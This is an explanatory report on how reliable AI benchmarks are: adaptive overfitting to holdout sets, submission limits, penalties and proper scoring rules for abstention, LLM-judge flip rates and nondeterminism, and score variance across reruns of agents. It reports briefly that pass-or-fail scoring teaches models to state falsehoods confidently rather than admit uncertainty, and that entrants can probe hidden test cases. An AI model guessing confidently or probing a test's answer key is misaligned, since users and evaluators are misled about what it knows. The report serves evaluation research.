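Dwork and colleagues' second program, SparseValidate, adds no noise. It answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout, such as whether a model has overfitted, and stops after a fixed number of yeses. If at most 3 of 100 answers can be yes, there are 166,751 possible sequences of answers instead of 2^100, so the counting argument used for the Ladder applies here too.

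### Submission limits and a final set

These results are the strongest theoretical argument against exact, repeatable feedback, but not against exact grading, because organizers can grade exactly and reveal less. The simplest way to do this is to limit submissions and rank entrants on a final set they have never had feedback on.

A final set works better than the Ladder when the test is small. With 300 hidden questions, as in GAIA, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 percent chance that 100 agents fixed in advance all score within 12 points of their expected scores. For 100 adaptive submissions under the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's proof gives a bound of about 50 points at best. Both figures are worst cases, but the gap is large, and the final set needs no special mechanism.

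Real entrants may also do less damage than the attack suggests. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recompute the leaderboard of a Kaggle photo-quality competition from 1,785 submissions by 200 teams. They found little overfitting, and the new ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. Their explanation is that entrants who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

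*The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) invites teams to build agents that write algorithms for problems such as vehicle routing. The competition opens in January 2027. In its main track, the organizers run each team's code on private test cases at most once a day during each week-long round. Teams see their score on every case, or the reason for a zero, but not the program's logs, run times or solution values, because these could reveal the cases. A team could still learn about the cases from the reason for a zero, by writing code that crashes whenever a case has a certain property. The rules forbid extracting the cases and holding several accounts.

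Only a team's best submission in each round counts. If a team makes seven equally good submissions whose scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.35 points too high on average. The final uses new problems and a private dataset, so this inflation doesn't carry over.

In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), entrants predict whether a language model that solved a mathematics problem would also solve altered versions of it. The private test set covers 30 problems and several models, for a total of about 240 yes-or-no predictions, and a live leaderboard shows the results on this set. These conditions suit Blum and Hardt's attack, which would reach about 58 percent on average with thirty submissions of random answers. One of the organizers' two baseline methods scored the same on sample data. The organizers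 limit the number of submissions, run them without internet access and check for rule-breaking after the deadline, so the risk from this attack depends largely on how low the limit is.

Once organizers publish detailed results on a final set, they need new questions for the next competition. A permanent leaderboard such as GAIA's has no closing date on which to use a final set. Limiting feedback also does not help if agents obtain the answers in some other way.

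### Why pass-or-fail scoring rewards guessing

The scoring rule affects which agents look best even if nobody learns anything about the key. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a pass-or-fail test gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. An agent that answers with probability p of being right expects p points, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. They argue that developers who tune models to such tests teach them to state falsehoods confidently. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. *Nature* published a version of the argument as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

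*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where a model that knows nothing still has a real chance of guessing correctly. On open-ended questions, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is

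p − λ(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set λ/(1 + λ) equal to t and solve, which gives

λ = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. If an agent is 80 percent sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If it is 70 percent sure, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should abstain. (Kalai and colleagues' preprint gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that corresponds to t = 2/3.) On a four-option test, a penalty of 1/3 gives a blind guess an expected score of zero.

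SimpleQA results in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, show how much the scoring rule can matter. SimpleQA is a test of factual questions. The last three rows below apply different penalties to the published percentages.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
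| Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini leads only if the penalty is below about 0.04. With a penalty of 1 or 3, though, both models do worse than one that never answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right only 46 percent of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to both, because neither model knew about a penalty when it took the test.

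### Proper scoring rules

A penalty tests only whether the agent's confidence is above or below t. It treats an agent that is 76 percent sure exactly like one that is 99 percent sure. A *proper scoring rule* asks for a probability and gives the best expected score to an agent that states its true belief. The Brier score is one. If the agent believes that it is right with probability p but states r, its expected penalty is

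p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when r equals p.

The two methods are closely related. Multiplying the penalty rule's payoffs by 1 − t leaves the best choice unchanged and gives 1 − t points for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. An agent with confidence r answers at every threshold below r. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns r − r²/2 if its answer is right and −r²/2 if it is wrong. This equals half of

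(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − Brier penalty.

A score that combines correctness with the Brier penalty is equivalent to testing the agent at every threshold. The Brier score should not be used alone, because an agent could get a perfect penalty of zero by giving nonsense answers and stating 0 percent confidence in them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that even among real answers, a better Brier score can come from either more accurate stated probabilities or better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

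### Objections to penalties

The choice of the threshold t is partly arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues would like the penalty to reflect the real harm of a wrong answer, but concede that this is impractical because the harm varies with the task and the user. They propose stating t in the instructions so that an agent can adapt to any threshold. *TIAR* (2026) objects to rewards of +1, −1 and 0 because they fix the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are. Its method for training models to abstain varies the reward for abstaining with the model's success rate on the question.

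Kalai and colleagues also admit that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. Some errors are worse than others, and a useful reply may leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question.

Penalties also make the grader's errors do more damage to an agent's score. With t = 0.75, a false rejection lowers the score by 4 points instead of 1, because it turns +1 into −3. The grader in the earlier example rejects 10 percent of correct answers and accepts 2 percent of incorrect ones, so an agent would have to be 83 percent sure, rather than 75 percent, for answering to be worthwhile. If the grader rejected 25 percent of correct answers, even an agent that was certain would gain nothing by answering. An exact-match program that rejects "the Eiffel Tower" therefore needs fixing before anyone attaches a penalty to its verdicts.

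An incentive helps only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives some reason to think models can. In 1,000 trials, GPT-4o abstained more often when the probabilities it assigned to its answers indicated low confidence. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other factors tested.

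### Guessing by agents

An agent can guess about what to do as well as about facts. If a user's request leaves out a necessary detail, the agent can ask for it or guess. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that under most current scoring, guessing scores at least as well as asking, because asking uses up steps and a lucky guess earns full credit. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, an agent that takes extra steps to check its work may reach the step limit and fail.

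There is little evidence from agents on how much this matters. In September 2025, Peter Kirgis reported on *Insights*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's news page, that GPT-5 guessed less often than the older o3 on AssistantBench, a web-search benchmark, and was right more often when it answered. This fits OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 is better calibrated. The scoring rule did not change, so the result does not show that a penalty would make agents guess less.

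*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when to act, using pairs of tasks in which the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. In some, the agent finds a legal hold or a "DO NOT DELETE" tag partway through its work. An agent that always acts fails half the tasks. However, agents can hold back in many ways, such as by finishing the safe part of a job and refusing the rest. The benchmark's judge must therefore decide whether the agent changed course or only mentioned the risk in a footnote, which exact matching cannot do.

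*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) rewards evidence instead of stated confidence, and its core score needs no model judge. Agents look for the most dangerous of 1,035 possible double failures in a power grid. Each agent can run an exact check on 80 of them and report 20. One score counts a reported case only if the agent checked it, so a lucky guess gets no credit. The false-safe rate is the share of dangerous cases that the agent did not both check and report. With 52 dangerous cases and room to report only 20, even a perfect agent has a false-safe rate of 62 percent, so the figure is useful only for comparing agents.

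## Experiments that grade the same output again

The calculations so far assumed a flip rate for the grader. Researchers measure this rate by grading saved outputs again with identical instructions, so any change in verdict must come from the grader or the machines that run it.

Regrading takes much less time than running agents again. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents wrote follow-ups to existing scientific papers. The agents took 1,943 hours to produce 135 submissions, while grading took 63 hours.

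### What a flip rate measures

Suppose a judge grades one output ten times and passes it seven times. Ten verdicts form 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of those pairs disagree, so the flip rate for that output is 47 percent. Ayyagari calculates this rate for every output and averages the results.

Other studies report the share of outputs whose verdict changed at least once. This share is larger than the rate at which two gradings disagree, and it grows with the number of gradings. Ayyagari's main judge changed its verdict at least once in ten gradings on 12.5 percent of the comparisons in Arena-Hard, but two gradings picked at random disagreed on 4.9 percent. An estimate based on how evenly the verdicts split is that four gradings would have shown a change on about 9 percent.

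A judge's flip rate sets a minimum for its error rate but no maximum, since a judge that never flips could still be wrong every time. If an output has one right verdict, at least one of two different verdicts on it is wrong, so the error rate is at least half the flip rate. A judge that flips 5 percent of the time, for example, is wrong at least 2.5 percent of the time.

An experiment on physics marking shows that reproducibility is weak evidence of correctness. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions five times each at temperature zero. Given the correct solutions, the model gave the same mark all five times on 93.4 percent of the answers. The researchers then replaced the solutions with false ones, for example by flipping a sign or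 multiplying the result by ten. The share of answers with identical marks fell only to 89.5 percent, but the average error rose from 11 to 37 percent of the available marks.

### Four judges, ten regradings

Ayyagari's experiment is the largest of these regrading experiments and used saved answers from ten language models. The main judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other three were Claude models from Anthropic. Each judge used one fixed model version at temperature zero.

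In Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, the judge compared each model's answer with a fixed answer from an early version of GPT-4 and chose one or declared a tie. AlpacaEval 2 works the same way with 805 prompts and a later version of GPT-4. Any change of verdict counted as a flip, including a change from a win to a tie. MT-Bench uses scores instead of comparisons, so Ayyagari took pairs of models and counted how often the lead on a question changed.

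| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

The judges differed mainly in how many outputs they graded inconsistently. For every judge, two gradings of such an output disagreed between 34 and 40 percent of the time on the two comparison benchmarks. Most of these outputs had closely split verdicts. Only 26 percent of Gemini's unstable Arena-Hard comparisons had a single dissenting verdict out of ten.

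The MT-Bench column leaves out the follow-up questions because the judges saw them without the earlier conversation. A request to revise "your previous answer" makes little sense without that answer. For Gemini, the lead changed on 7.5 percent of the follow-up questions and 5.4 percent of the first ones, so missing context probably makes a judge less stable.

Ayyagari treats the flip rate as a property of the judge, but an earlier pilot suggests that it also depends on which answers are compared. In the pilot, Haiku compared answers from two Gemini models on 80 Arena-Hard prompts and flipped 2.9 percent of the time, about twenty times its rate in the main experiment. In the main experiment, one of the two answers was always the old GPT-4 answer, so more of the comparisons may have been easy. The judges also replied in a different format in the pilot, so it is unclear which change raised the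 flip rate.

In the pilot, swapping the two answers left Haiku's flip rate almost unchanged, at 2.86 and 2.89 percent, so the flips were not explained by model judges' common tendency to favor whichever answer comes first or second. One of the two models compared was clearly stronger, however, so position could still matter in closer contests.

It also showed that about 24 percent of Gemini's replies contained no readable verdict, because the explanation ran until it reached the length limit. Ayyagari excluded these replies and required a fixed format in the main experiment, where at least 99.8 percent of verdicts were readable. A grading program that counted unreadable replies as failures would have falsely rejected outputs because of this fault.

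### What flips do to a ranking

Gemini's flips hardly affected its leaderboard. The best model, the top three and the top five were the same in every regrading, and no model changed from beating the GPT-4 baseline to losing to it.

This is expected when verdicts are averaged. If two gradings disagree 4.94 percent of the time, the variance of a verdict is at most about 0.025, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Over 500 prompts, the standard deviation of a model's win rate due to regrading is then at most 0.7 percentage points, so only models with very similar win rates are likely to change places.

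Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B were two such models, winning 39.6 and 39.3 percent of their AlpacaEval comparisons. Their order reversed in four of Gemini's ten gradings. At Gemini's average flip rate, chance alone would reverse a lead that small about a third of the time.

The other judges' rankings were less stable. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard changed in at least 51 percent of the pairs of regradings. Haiku's top five changed in at least 36 percent of the pairs, despite its flip rate of 0.13 percent, because two models were almost tied for fifth place. A low flip rate doesn't guarantee a stable ranking when models' scores are close.

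Five hundred prompts are too few to separate most adjacent models on Gemini's Arena-Hard leaderboard, so a stable ranking does not mean that the differences are real.

Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other, based on price tiers, generations and public leaderboard positions, or in two cases on Ayyagari's own judgment. For 14 of the pairs, Gemini picked the same winner in all ten gradings, but in two of those 14 it picked the model expected to lose. Answer length may explain one of these two results, since the expected winner wrote much shorter answers.

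The experiment has several limits:

- All four judges ran on one Google cloud platform, and Ayyagari works at Google. Their flip rates could be different on other servers.
- Ayyagari did not turn off caching, in which a server returns a stored reply to a repeated request. Caching hides flips, so the true rates may be higher. If it affected Haiku more than the others, it could explain part of Haiku's apparent stability.
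- Gemini used its lowest reasoning setting. Ayyagari doesn't know whether more reasoning would make it steadier or give it more chances to change its mind.
- About 13 percent of the Arena-Hard answers hit a length limit and stopped before they were complete. The judges saw the same incomplete answers every time, so this doesn't invalidate the flip rates, but they might differ for complete answers.

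Ayyagari plans to publish the verdict data needed to check the calculations, and for now offers it on request.

### Short answers, essays and whole papers

Yeadon and colleagues had the same model mark short answers and essays, and their experiment shows how much the task matters. When the model graded each short answer five times without a solution to compare against, it gave the same mark every time for 89.4 percent of them. Marks that changed usually moved by one point, and the larger changes were mostly on questions with several steps.

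The essay grades were much less stable. The model marked 60 scripts, each with five essays of about 300 words on subjects such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Over six gradings at temperature zero, no script got the same total every time. The totals varied by a standard deviation of about 3 marks out of 100, and some changed by as much as 15 marks.

The scales explain part of this contrast. Most of the short questions were worth one or two marks, so the model had only two or three possible marks to give. It could give an essay anything from 0 to 20, and a script's total matches only if any changes across its five essays cancel out. A pass mark would hide most of this variation. With a standard deviation of 3, a script that averages 6 marks above the pass mark would fail about 2 percent of the time, and one that averages 1 mark above it would fail about 37 percent. The flip rate for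 essays would therefore depend heavily on how many scripts averaged close to the pass mark.

Regrading can also miss an ambiguity in the rules. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 model judges marked the same answers from a mock Thai bar examination. The official marking rules do not specify how to treat an answer that reaches the right conclusion but omits the decisive statute. On three such answers, most models gave average marks in or near 5 to 8 out of 10, in line with two of the examiners. The third examiner gave 1 or 2. A model that returned 7 every time would have a flip rate of zero, even though qualified examiners disagree about what the rules require.

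Lee, Kim and colleagues' benchmark is closer to the work people now give to agents. Each submission consists of a paper, its code and its experiment logs. The judge, also an agent, inspects these files and answers a long list of questions, such as whether the numbers in the paper match the logs. Under the strict rule, a submission passes only if it meets every condition.

Two judges each graded the same 52 submissions four times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5 percent of the submissions (95 percent interval, 79 to 94), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7 percent (47 to 68). The intervals do not overlap. Each submission also received a pass or fail on an integrity check, which looks for false or unsupported claims. GPT-6 Astra gave the same result on this check all four times for 86.5 percent of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did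 so for 69.2 percent.

GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent on whether a submission was both honest and complete, but this is weak evidence that it grades reliably. By its own majority verdicts, only one of the benchmark's 135 submissions met both conditions, and a judge that failed every submission would have been just as consistent. Requiring both conditions makes grades less consistent for submissions close to passing, where a changed answer to one question is enough to change the grade.

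These figures count any change over four gradings, so they can't be compared directly with Ayyagari's flip rates. Even so, Opus 5.5 changed its overall grade on 42 percent of the submissions. An agent used as a judge can vary in more ways than a model that reads one answer, because it also decides which files to open and what to check.

### Why temperature zero does not fix the output

At temperature zero, a model always picks the word fragment, or token, with the highest score. Its output would be repeatable if the scores were always the same, but computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order in which they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

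Language models add up thousands of numbers at a time. A server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software may split the additions differently for large and small batches to use the chip fully. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the server.

Most of these differences have no effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can decide which one the model picks. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the reply can change too. Ayyagari's judges wrote an explanation before giving their verdict, so a small difference in the explanation could lead to a different verdict.

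At least two other causes are possible. Many large models are divided into parts called experts and send each token to only a few of them. In some designs, other requests in the batch affect which experts have room for a token. A provider may also spread requests over different generations of chips. Ayyagari saw only the judges' replies, so the experiment could not separate these causes.

Yeadon and colleagues repeated the essay marking with two companies that both host DeepSeek-V3.2. The two sets of marks ranked the scripts almost identically and differed by only about 2 marks on average. The researchers concluded that the instability was intrinsic to the model. The comparison makes switching between companies an unlikely cause, but it doesn't establish that the model is the cause. Both companies may process requests in batches, so rounding could still be responsible.

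In their temperature test, 91 to 97 percent of marks on the short answers were identical over five gradings at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8, which is no worse than at zero. The paper does not explain this surprising result. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate at temperature 1 was nearly five times its rate at zero. Lowering the temperature clearly makes some judges more consistent, but finding out how much requires testing the particular judge and task.

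### Making the additions come out the same

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab set out to remove the effect of batching. Its engineers rewrote normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in which batch size affected the order of additions. With the new code, the chip adds the numbers for each request in the same order no matter how many other requests it is handling. The company calls this property *batch invariance*.

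In one test, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. With ordinary software, the model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant code, all 1,000 replies were identical.

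The batch-invariant method is slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with a better attention routine. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, built on the method soon afterward and reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent.

The slowdown may matter little for a benchmark, since grading often takes far less time than running the agents. But the benchmark's owners have to run the judge themselves, because a customer of a hosted model can't change the provider's software. The guarantee also applies only to one setup, since a different chip or software version may add the numbers in another order.

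With batch invariance, a judge that is almost evenly split between pass and fail will give the same verdict every time, but the decision is still close, and a harmless change to the prompt could reverse the verdict. Repeatability is most useful for checking a published score or finding a fault, because another person can reproduce exactly what the judge did.

### When the judge changes version

Switching to a new version of a judge can change the scores much more than regrading with the same version does. Ayyagari had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, grade the same saved answers. On Arena-Hard, the two versions disagreed about the order of roughly 5 of the 45 pairs of models, while two gradings by the same version typically disagreed about 2.

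The absolute marks changed more. On MT-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 gave an average of 8.33 out of 10, and Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.64. A developer comparing scores from the old and new judges could see a drop of about 0.7 points even if the quality of the answers had not changed.

Staying on one version avoids this only as long as the provider keeps it available. Ayyagari had planned the same comparison for two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. Providers can also change their servers or software without changing a model's version number. Regrading saved outputs with the new judge makes old and new scores comparable again. Without those outputs, researchers can't tell how much of a change in scores came from the judge.

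### Averaging repeated verdicts

Ayyagari recommends grading every output at least five times and publishing all the verdicts. This gives a good estimate of the judge's average flip rate over a whole benchmark, but little information about any one output. Even if an output passes five times in a row, a 95 percent interval for the chance that it fails the next time still extends above 40 percent.

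Repeated grading can also replace a single verdict with a vote. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge grades each submission four times, and a condition counts as met only if at least three of the four verdicts say so. If the judge would pass a condition 90 percent of the time, the vote passes it about 95 percent of the time, and the flip rate falls from 18 to about 10 percent. If the judge is evenly split, the vote passes the condition only 31 percent of the time, because ties count as failures. The flip rate falls only from 50 to 43 percent. The vote thus helps least where the judge is least certain, and it makes the benchmark stricter. (These calculations assume that the four gradings are independent.)

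Even unlimited regrading of an output would show only the judge's average score for it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that averaging repeated calls to a judge makes its scores more stable but not more accurate.

The physics essays show the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the scripts in a similar order each time, with an average correlation of 0.82 to 0.85 between gradings. Its correlation with the human markers' ranking averaged 0.15 without marking guidance and was slightly negative with it. Averaging the six gradings would make the model's ranking steadier, but there is no reason to expect it to move closer to the human one. The human ranking is a weak standard, though, because the five markers hardly agreed with one another, so the experiment can't establish whether the model's ranking is worse than theirs.

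### Regrading with a program

GameEngineBench, which grades agents' work with program checks, provides a useful contrast. Its developers regraded 1,210 submissions and got the same verdict every time.

The count alone doesn't rule out a low flip rate. With no changes in 1,210 regradings, the 95 percent upper limit on the flip rate is about 0.25 percent. Claude Haiku's rate on Arena-Hard was 0.13 percent, and a judge with that rate would have about a one in five chance of producing no flips in 1,210 regradings.

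People can check a program's code for anything that could make its verdict vary, which is a stronger reason to trust it than consistent results on regrading. Regrading tests whether they missed something. If a program's verdict does change, its developers can look for the cause and remove it. With a hosted model judge, they can usually only measure how often the verdict changes and allow for that in the score.

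## Experiments that run the same agent again

With a deterministic grader, a score can change only when the agent's outputs change. To measure how much those outputs vary by chance, researchers rerun the agent on the same tasks with the same model, instructions and tools.

### One entry, 21 scores

The third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 3) was a Kaggle competition for systems that solve problems at the level of national and international olympiads. Every answer was a whole number from 0 to 99,999, and a program compared it with a hidden key, so grading required no interpretation.

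*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The entry has five hours on a single chip to answer 50 problems, or about 340 seconds for each. It starts eight attempts at a problem with different random seeds, stops early if four agree, and otherwise takes a weighted vote. Nitarach submitted it unchanged 21 times. The scores ranged from 34 to 42 out of 50, with a mean of 39.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7.

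Voting reduces the randomness of single attempts, but when the right answer and a wrong one are both common, the vote can still pick either. The time limit adds more randomness, because a slow machine completes fewer attempts. Nitarach attributes part of the variation to the machines but did not measure how much.

The number of problems passed in 50 independent verdicts with this pass rate would have a standard deviation of 2.9. By that measure, differences between reruns account for about a third of the variance, and the rest comes from which 50 problems the organizers happened to choose.

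One variant of the system, which told the model to write code first, scored 41. That looked like an improvement, but the variant scored 38 and 34 when Nitarach submitted it again. If the original system's scores are roughly normally distributed, the original would score 41 or more about 24 percent of the time. Nitarach lists 13 variants that use the same model. Even if none of them made a difference, there was about a 97 percent chance that at least one would score 41 or more on its first run.

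The same caution applies to some of the paper's negative findings. Nitarach concludes that mixing in more kinds of prompt steadily lowers the score, but the three mixtures were run only once each and scored 40, 40 and 38, all within one standard deviation of the original mean. The comparison with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, is much better supported. Three runs with the same number of attempts per problem scored 35, 28 and 30, about eight points lower on average.

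### What keeping the best run rewards

A leaderboard that keeps each entrant's highest score gives an advantage to anyone who submits often. The table shows the expected best score for two systems that both average 39.3. The first system's scores vary as much as Nitarach's, and the second is an invented system whose scores have a standard deviation of 3.

| Submissions of the same system | Expected best, standard deviation 1.7 | Expected best, standard deviation 3 |
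|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 41.3 | 42.8 |
| 10 | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| 21 | 42.5 | 45.0 |
| 42 | 43.0 | 45.8 |

Nitarach used all 42 available submissions and calls each one a lottery ticket. Nitarach estimates that a single submission has a 5.6 percent chance of scoring 42 or more, so 42 submissions have a 91 percent chance of reaching that score at least once. Nitarach advises resubmitting the unmodified system instead of using submissions on new prompts. That is sensible for an entrant, but it doesn't make the system better at mathematics.

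The table also shows that keeping the best run favors erratic systems. *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026), a talk by another participant, reports that the final ranking differed greatly from the earlier one and that the best-scoring public notebook had high variance. Nakago argues that if 200 entrants submitted a system like that, about four would reach 45, and a steadier system with a higher average would have almost no chance of winning. For example, a system with a mean of 39 and a standard deviation of 3 reaches 45 about 2 percent of the time. For a system with a mean of 41 and a standard deviation of 1, a score of 45 is four standard deviations above the mean.

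Much of the variance came from how systems managed their time. The problems arrived one at a time in random order, so a system had to decide how long to spend on each without knowing what came next. In Nakago's luckiest scenario, a system answers the easy problems quickly, spends longer on the medium ones and gambles on an early answer to the hardest. Such a gamble can even raise the average score. Suppose 30 percent of attempts at a hard problem give the right answer and 50 percent give the same wrong one. The first attempt is right 30 percent of the time, while a vote over many attempts is nearly always wrong.

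The organizers took some account of chance by running the same submission twice and using the average, according to Yoshihara (2026), *SOTAのさらに先へ*, a set of slides by another AIMO 3 participant. Yoshihara does not say at which stage they did this. The rule probably applied only to the final ranking on 50 private problems, because the leaderboard scores that Nitarach lists for single submissions are all whole numbers, and averages of two runs would often have ended in a half.

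Averaging two runs lowers the standard deviation of Nitarach's system from 1.7 to 1.2 and its chance of reaching 42 from 5.6 to about 1.2 percent. Averaging is less effective when there are many entrants. If 200 entrants use the erratic system (mean 39, standard deviation 3), the chance that at least one averages 45 or more is still about 37 percent. Nakago suggests showing all the problems at the start, which would remove the luck in managing time. Nakago also suggests accepting several answers with stated confidence, though that would be harder to understand and would give entrants more ways to probe the answer key.

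Some organizers prefer the higher score to the average. Teams in a competition on the platform AIcrowd could choose two final submissions, and an organizer wrote in the discussion *Note for our final evaluation* that "we will take the higher one instead of the average." A participant whose identical code had succeeded once and failed once asked whether to choose the best submission twice. Doing so helps if both copies get a fresh run, because the higher of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean.

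GAIA's leaderboard also keeps the best run, and it has no final round to correct the result. If an agent has a true pass rate of 80 percent on the 300 hidden questions, and half the variance in its score comes from reruns, the score has a standard deviation of 1.6 points from run to run. The best of ten runs would then be about 2.5 points too high on average. Readers could subtract this only if they knew how many runs the developer had made, including any it never submitted.

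Scores can drop a lot after a best run is selected. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), the organizers scored each team's best public submission on a hidden test. In the planning track, the average score fell by 11.3 points. Lucky public runs can explain only part of this drop, because the hidden test was different and teams may have tuned their agents to the public one.

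Best-run scoring and pass@k both benefit from repetition, but best-run scoring uses one complete set of answers, while pass@k can credit each problem to a different attempt. Nitarach cites an analysis by the competition's hosts in which gpt-oss-120b had a pass@20 of about 45.5 out of 50 on the private problems, and a pass@100 of about 49. No entrant could turn these pass@k results directly into a score, because choosing the right attempt for each problem requires the answer key. The overall prize required a score of 47, which nobody reached, according to Nakago.

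### Sixty thousand coding attempts

AIMO 3 tested one kind of task on a small number of problems. Bjarnason and colleagues' ten runs of DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified were part of a larger experiment. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, then ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the benchmark's 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. The table gives the results for four of the twelve combinations.

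| Model and harness | Temperature | Average pass rate | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |

Across all twelve, the highest and lowest of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, a wider gap than there usually is between two runs. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, single runs of two equally good agents would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time and by at least 3 points about a sixth of the time. Many papers report improvements of this size from one run per agent.

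The variance from reruns differs between agents. It is about half of the variance expected from 500 independent verdicts for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, and about a quarter for Devstral-2 with nano-agent. Both fractions are rough, because ten runs give only an approximate standard deviation.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the runs repeatable, and it did not reduce the spread of scores in any of the comparisons. DeepSWE-preview's pass rate with nano-agent fell by 11 points, while Devstral-2's score hardly changed, going from 63.5 percent at its usual temperature to 63.8 percent at zero.

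Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two attempts at the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature zero. In one example at temperature zero, two attempts by Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, after which one planned to search for a particular class and the other planned to check the source code. The first searched a single file and later put its repair in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

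Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to take a different path. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes a task worth 28 points that involves several applications. One model's score on it ranged from 0 to 19 points (0.679 of the total), although the software started in the same state each time. On another task, two models had the same best score of 0.80, but one of them did much worse in some of its other runs. The average score on a whole benchmark varies less than the score on a single task. If scores on 100 independent tasks each had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of their average would be only 0.03.

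Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of each agent, assuming the median standard deviation, an 80 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent significance level. A 1-point improvement takes 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts per agent. A 10-point difference can show up in a single run. These estimates do not account for variation due to the choice of tasks.

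### The machine as part of the test

An agent that installs software and runs programs needs memory and processor time, so two laboratories whose computers have different limits can get different scores from the same agent on the same tasks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out at a command line.

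Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated this amount as a hard limit and shut down any attempt that exceeded it, even briefly, while the official leaderboard's system tolerated short peaks. Anthropic then compared six settings, from the strict limit to no limit, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

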